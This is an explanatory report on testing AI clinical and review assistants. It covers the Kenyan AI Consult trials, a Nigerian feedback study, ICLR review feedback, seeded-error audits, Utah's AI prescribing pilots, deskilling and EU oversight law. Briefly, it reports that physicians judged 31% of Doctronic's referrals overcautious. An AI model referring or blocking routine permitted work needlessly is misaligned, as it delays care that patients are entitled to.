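From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's account gives 20,859 visits with AI and the paper gives 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult.

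The table gives results for the main period, from 1 March. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and are approximate.

| Errors in | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

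Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (Fleiss' kappa was 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it probably didn't create this one. A preference for fuller notes shared by the raters could have contributed to the difference, because clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes.

OpenAI funded the study, employed seven of its 18 authors, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Keeping the raters unaware of the groups reduces the risk of bias, but an independent replication would still be valuable.

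Penda also worked hard to get clinicians to use the tool. It tracked how many visits ended with a red signal still in place, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the non-AI group, the software ran the same checks without displaying them, so Penda could compare the two groups. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both, which suggests that clinicians often ignored the alerts or didn't see them. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, offered coaching and told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other.

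In the first month, before this campaign, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6.4% and 4.3%, and both could be due to chance. The campaign probably helped, but Penda had also made the tool faster and improved its instructions during that month. Acting on alerts also took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without.

Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which any part of the record was marked red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but there was no such fall in the other group. This is some evidence against carelessness, though clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoided alerts.

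The colours carried real information about diagnosis and treatment, but none about whether the clinician had ordered the right tests:

| Final signal | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Raters found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a green signal for treatment, so a clinician who takes that signal as approval would trust it far too much.

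### The 2026 randomised trial

A larger test of patient outcomes began in 16 Penda clinics four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which now ran on a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no role in it, but had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool.

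The officers saw 9,691 patients, of whom 9,347 were in the main analysis. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

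Physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. The claim in the title of University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* is based on these ratings. More concrete measures showed little change. Officers with AI were no better at using antibiotics correctly for fever, and they diagnosed high blood pressure about as often as the control group. Antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient, while running the model cost $0.04, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

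### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. From the raw counts, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{102/4{,}591}{94/4{,}560} \approx 1.08$$

which is slightly unfavourable to the AI. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 comes from a model that allows for differences between clinics and between officers. This matters because the trial randomised officers, only about six per clinic, and the two groups of patients ended up with a very different mix of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

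The next table combines these real patient numbers with invented failure rates. It assumes that failure is four times as common at Zimmerman and that AI reduces it by a quarter at both clinics.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3% of 1,088 = 32.6 | 4% of 401 = 16.0 |
| Pipeline | 0.75% of 90 = 0.7 | 1% of 585 = 5.9 |
| **Both clinics** | **33.3 of 1,178 (2.8%)** | **21.9 of 986 (2.2%)** |

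The AI helps at each clinic but looks harmful overall because most of its patients went to the clinic with more failures, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Something similar probably happened in the trial, but confirming it would require the real failure rates at each clinic. Differences between officers may also have contributed. The raw rate counts every patient equally, so a few busy officers with many failures can raise it, whereas the model gives those officers less weight.

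The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is imprecise. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the adjusted reduction in odds, and the AI group had more failures.

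### What clinicians did with red alerts

A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly: 918. Neutral: 40. Somewhat or clearly not: 42 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully: 195. Partly: 573. Not at all: 232 |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | Yes: 284. No: 716 |

About 92% of the advice was acceptable, but clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified. Much of the potential benefit was therefore lost after the AI raised the alert.

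Clinicians ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed at least some of it. Most of these clinicians had probably acted on one part of the advice and left out another. Designers could put the most important action first or have the software show which actions remain undone.

The panel may have been too hard on the clinicians, since it worked from written records. A clinician may have known that the patient couldn't afford a test or had already refused it. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Safe advice can also be unnecessary. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong.

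### Fewer rated errors without a measured patient benefit

The low number of treatment failures is enough to explain why the trial found no significant benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A trial would need more than 30,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, according to the usual sample-size formula with their allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

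Failures were rare partly because most of the illnesses were mild. In the 2025 study, raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 4% of the patients Penda reached by phone eight days later were not feeling better (3.8% with AI and 4.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance). Someone who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually recover anyway. Reducing such errors may still be worthwhile, for example to slow antibiotic resistance, but it will hardly affect recovery within two weeks.

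Short follow-up is a weak explanation for the lack of observed benefit, at least for high blood pressure. Longer follow-up could reveal benefits that take years to appear, such as prevented strokes, but these would require more diagnosis or treatment at the start. The trial found no increase in either. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% in the AI group and 24% in the control group started treatment, a difference that could be due to chance.

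Ignored alerts probably reduced any benefit. The trial offered no incentives for using the tool, unlike the 2025 campaign, and median consultations lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Some officers in the control group may also have learned from AI Consult during the earlier study, which would make the groups more alike. Ignored or unseen alerts can also endanger patients. Early in the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts to give oxygen and reassess the child's breathing. The alerts were not reliably visible at that stage, so the clinician may never have seen them.

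*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ratings based on notes exaggerate the benefit. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a care plan for each patient, read feedback from a language model and revised the plan. The model commented on every plan instead of interrupting only for suspected errors. A physician then examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

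The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the feedback improved care in 95% of cases. The physicians who had seen the patients found errors in 64.2% of the original plans. The share was 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Academic physicians also rated both versions from the records of 59 patients, whom the researchers chose because the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful, or the revised plan as much more or much less harmful than the original. The share of plans in which these academic physicians found errors was 15.8 points lower for the revised plans. For the same patients, the treating physicians found a reduction of 3.6 points, which could also be due to chance.

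With so few patients, part of the gap between the two groups of raters may be due to chance. The academics may also have been right about some benefits, since much of the disagreement was about untreated high blood pressure. But laboratory results also gave little support for the feedback. It led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests, and one was positive, a lower rate than when the researchers tested adults with relevant symptoms. Similar ratings in Kenya may therefore overstate how much care improved there.

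The Nigerian study also shows that a person may do little to filter the AI's advice. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, and 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random. Incomplete notes were part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the suggestions about tests improved, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

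### Feedback on peer reviews

A much larger experiment tested the same order of work on peer reviewers for ICLR, an AI conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews to receive feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 commented on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system removed trivial comments and sent nothing if it found no problem.

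Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted 17.7% of all suggestions. Those who revised their reviews used a larger share of the suggestions when they had received fewer. This fits the concern about alert fatigue, although Thakkar and colleagues didn't randomly vary the number of suggestions. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. All the pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received.

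The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates don't show whether decisions became more accurate, because better reviews could lead to both acceptances and rejections. The feedback mostly asked reviewers to be more specific. It rarely told them they had misunderstood a paper, because the system had to be certain and quote the passage that proved it. That rule kept false alarms down, but it probably also left many of the reviewers' factual mistakes uncorrected.

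## Testing the combined system before and after deployment

AI Consult improved clinicians' notes in a trial in Kenya, but the trial did not establish that patients did better. An organisation that tested only the notes would have been too optimistic about the system. The first step in a test is therefore to choose what to measure.

### A test in six steps

1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as missed cancers or filings with false citations, and the smallest improvement worth having. Do this before anyone sees results.
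2. Collect recent cases with known answers from the organisation's own work. Run the AI on them and keep its output hidden from staff. This measures the AI alone.
3. Have people handle the same cases with and without the AI. One group uses it on the first half of the cases and another group on the second half, so nobody sees a case twice and neither arrangement gets the easier cases.
4. Place seeded errors among the AI's outputs, at about the rate at which the AI really makes mistakes.
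5. Report separately how often reviewers accept wrong answers and how often they accept right ones, along with the time they take.
6. If the hybrid does better than the alternatives, run a field trial that randomly assigns staff or cases to work with or without the AI.

According to Sánchez, an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care treated past medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. When researchers simulated a version that used illness directly, the Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original algorithm predicted spending accurately, so testing it against spending would not have revealed the problem.

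The second step guards against a model that performs poorly on local cases. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. In 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't tell how often the model was wrong. A silent run could have revealed the problem before staff received any alerts.

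The best errors to plant in the fourth step are ones the system really made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when. If reviewers miss a planted error, software must withdraw it before anyone acts on it. In a hospital, mixing old cases into the queue is safer than altering advice about a current patient.

Seeds also give an estimate of the real errors that nobody found. If reviewers catch *s* of *S* seeded errors and also catch *n* real ones, the total number of real errors is about

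$$N \approx n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

If a team catches 60 of 100 planted errors and 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which the team missed about 20. If real errors are harder to find than planted ones, both numbers are higher.

### Error rates in the laboratory and at work

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. In both trials of physicians who saw altered ChatGPT recommendations, three of the six recommendations were wrong. Researchers have good reason to use such high error rates, because participants would otherwise see few errors. A participant who reviews 50 cases will see 15 errors if the AI is wrong 30% of the time. If it is wrong 2% of the time, she will see one on average and has a 36% chance of seeing none.

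But, as with the traffic-light ratings, a safeguard that looks good at these error rates could do harm when only 2% of the AI's answers are wrong. If it raises reviewers' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 1 point when the AI is right, overall accuracy rises by 9.5 points when half the answers are wrong but falls by 0.6 points when 2% are.

An organisation can correct for this if the experiment reported the two effects separately. Changes in reviewers' behaviour are harder to correct for, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A catch rate measured in a laboratory is therefore probably too high for a system that is seldom wrong. But participants in an experiment risk nothing by accepting a wrong answer, and a doctor with a real patient may check more carefully. Sánchez concludes that the experiments show that people are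 susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in practice.

Measuring the catch rate at a realistic error rate takes many cases. Estimating it to within about 10 percentage points requires roughly 96 seeded errors, or 4,800 answers if 2% are seeded with errors. Twelve reviewers who each handle 40 answers a day would review them in ten working days. If the AI already makes errors in 2% of answers, this seeding would double the error rate, so seeding 1% over a month may be better. A sensible compromise is to compare designs in a short experiment with many errors, then measure the chosen design's catch rate during ordinary work.

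### Process measures and outcomes

Process measures, such as the quality of notes or the number of errors raters find, are quick to collect. The organisation ultimately cares about outcomes like illness, financial loss and judgments reversed on appeal, and a system can improve on one kind of measure without improving on the other.

In colonoscopy, for example, AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor inspects the bowel. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it. Patients whose doctors have higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* points out that no randomised trial has yet shown that the AI reduces cancers or deaths. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny,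 and doctors using the AI also remove about 11% to 39% more growths that could not have become cancer.

One reason for the lack of such trials is their size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> at the usual significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. The table applies this to three invented outcomes that an AI reduces by a quarter.

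| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters find an error in the notes | 40% | 30% | about 350 |
| Patient returns still ill | 4% | 3% | about 5,300 |
| Patient suffers serious harm | 0.4% | 0.3% | about 55,000 |

A trial that randomises clinicians instead of patients needs even more patients, because one clinician's patients tend to have similar results. Few organisations can study outcomes this rare. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to compare rates of interval cancer, which is still an intermediate outcome rather than death. A law firm could wait decades for enough sanctions to compare two ways of checking briefs, so it will have to rely on process measures. A good one is the share of seeded false citations that reach the final draft, because it is only one step away from the harm.

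### Relaxing review in stages

An organisation can start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates, rather than settle the question before launch. Utah is doing this with an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit. The pilot began on 5 October 2026. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's three stages. The last column of the table shows the highest rate of serious errors compatible with seeing none by the end of each stage.

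| Patients | Review | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Depends on volume |

The bounds come from a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

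$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a medical app made serious errors with 3% of patients, a test on 100 patients would show no serious errors only about once in 20 attempts. A test on 500 patients with no serious errors is reassuring about common errors, but it is still compatible with six serious errors per 1,000 patients, or 60 if the app goes on to treat 10,000.

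The calculation also assumes that the physicians catch every serious error. If they catch half, the bounds double to 6% and 1.2%. The physicians see the AI's choice before they judge it, which makes agreement more likely. The comparison would be fairer if some of them chose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

To advance, the app must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", cases in which the patient doesn't qualify for the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). A sample of 100 prescriptions tests the first condition only roughly. An app whose long-run agreement was exactly 95% would fail nearly 40% of the time, and one at 90% would pass about 6% of the time.

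The second condition may test very little. Suppose 2% of applicants have a reason not to use the drug, such as pregnancy. The first 100 patients would include about two of them, and an app that missed half of all such cases would still have a one-in-four chance of getting both right. The state could test the app more thoroughly by submitting invented patients with each listed exclusion. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying the company tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. Those tests could cover rare exclusions well if the company included enough of them.

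In the third stage, errors become much harder to find. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a physician reviews about 100. At a serious error rate of 0.5%, five patients a month would get a bad prescription, and most monthly samples would contain none of them. At 0.1%, the first such error would appear in a sample after about ten months on average. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with harm that patients notice and report.

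Whether that is acceptable depends on the drugs. The pilot covers eight topical medicines, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes, is riskier and has larger review stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians will review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250.

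In Doctronic's first results, the rate of agreement between the AI and physicians depends on which decisions are counted. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The AI referred another 28% of all cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. Across both kinds of decision, physicians agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

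### Monitoring after launch

A test result applies to one version of the model, one mix of cases and one group of reviewers, and all three can change. TechTarget cites a warning by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, that vendors may alter a tool substantially after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. When an organisation tests a new version on past cases before releasing it to staff, it should check which answers changed as well as the total score. If a new version fixed 20 errors in 1,000 cases and introduced 20 others, its accuracy would be the same, but reviewers who had learned the old version's weaknesses would be looking for the old errors instead of the new ones.

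A change in the cases an AI handles can raise its error rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of routine cases and 10% of complicated ones. If complicated cases grow from a tenth of the total to three-tenths, the overall error rate almost doubles, from 1.9% to 3.7%. Nolla may face such a change. Fadul told KSL he hopes to extend the app to patients as young as 13, and that the company is exploring birth control. A clean record with acne creams for adults would be weak evidence that the app would do well with either.

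Many organisations could also track how often reviewers override the AI, but Sánchez points out that this rate is ambiguous. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers accept everything, that the AI is very accurate or that the workflow gives reviewers no chance to disagree. A high rate may reflect alert fatigue. Seeded errors help to separate these explanations. If overrides fall by half while reviewers still catch 60% of the seeded errors, the AI has probably improved or the cases have become easier. If the catch rate has also fallen by half, reviewers are probably checking less.

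The organisation should decide in advance which results will bring back full review, because once staff have moved to other work, there will be pressure to explain away a month of poor performance.

### Loss of skill

People who use AI regularly may get worse at working without it, which would also make them worse at judging its output. Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators in 1983. The first direct evidence from medicine came from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI for colonoscopy, the endoscopists' adenoma detection rate fell in procedures without AI.

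*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. The study's 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table compares procedures without AI in both studies. It shows the share in which endoscopists found an adenoma in the Polish study and a polyp of at least 5 mm in the Norwegian one.

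| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% of 795 | 28.3% of 1,075 | 31.9% of 678 |
| After exposure to AI | 22.4% of 648 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Both results could be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

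The Polish result may also have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections: the before and after patient groups differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long the endoscopists spent looking, and neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per phase in each experience group, to detect a change from 30% to 35%. The standard formula gives about 1,370 per phase, so the trial had only about an even chance of detecting that change in either group alone. It ended with more procedures than planned for the experienced group and fewer for the inexperienced group in the last phase. For experienced endoscopists, the interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage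 points. The apparent rise among inexperienced endoscopists mostly reflects a change in who did the procedures, since three with low detection rates did only 14 to 25 each in the last phase.

Experiments outside medicine have found a drop in unaided performance within a single session. In a reading test in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had AI help and 83 did not. On three final problems without AI, the people who had used it solved 76% and the others solved 89%. Those who had used AI also skipped more problems, so they may have lost patience more than ability. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after the researchers removed it. Weaker solvers may have asked for help more often, which could explain part of that difference.

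Such experiments can't show what happens to a skill that someone has practised for 20 years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but so far the only evidence that experienced doctors are losing skills this way is one disputed study.

Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well staff perform without AI. Detecting a fall in performance as large as the Polish one takes about 820 procedures in each period, so a clinic could audit a whole team but would struggle to audit a single doctor. For work that consists of reading images or documents, it would take less effort to test every reviewer on the same set of past cases with known answers.

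### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

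These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. As Sánchez explains, stand-alone high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products, which covers most medical devices that use AI, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

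In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green says the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe, and the human overseer takes the blame for failures that began with the agency or the vendor. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both for public review before adopting it.

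Much of the experimental evidence supports Green's first point. For instance, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output, which suggests that people who know about automation bias don't necessarily resist it. Sánchez adds that an organisation can satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop" by having someone sign off on recommendations without reading them. But Green's claim is too strong as a general rule. The endoscopists in Campagner and colleagues' collection raised the AI's accuracy by seven points. Some Article 14 duties are also easier than others, and a person who can't spot a subtle misdiagnosis may still be able to shut down a system that has plainly failed.

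Green's demand for evidence is therefore more useful than a blanket rejection of human oversight. Utah's pilots partly meet it, because the companies must reach measured targets before physicians reduce their oversight. However, the published targets cover how often the AI agrees with the physicians and whether patients are harmed, but not whether the physicians would catch a wrong prescription. The state could test that by planting a few wrong prescriptions.
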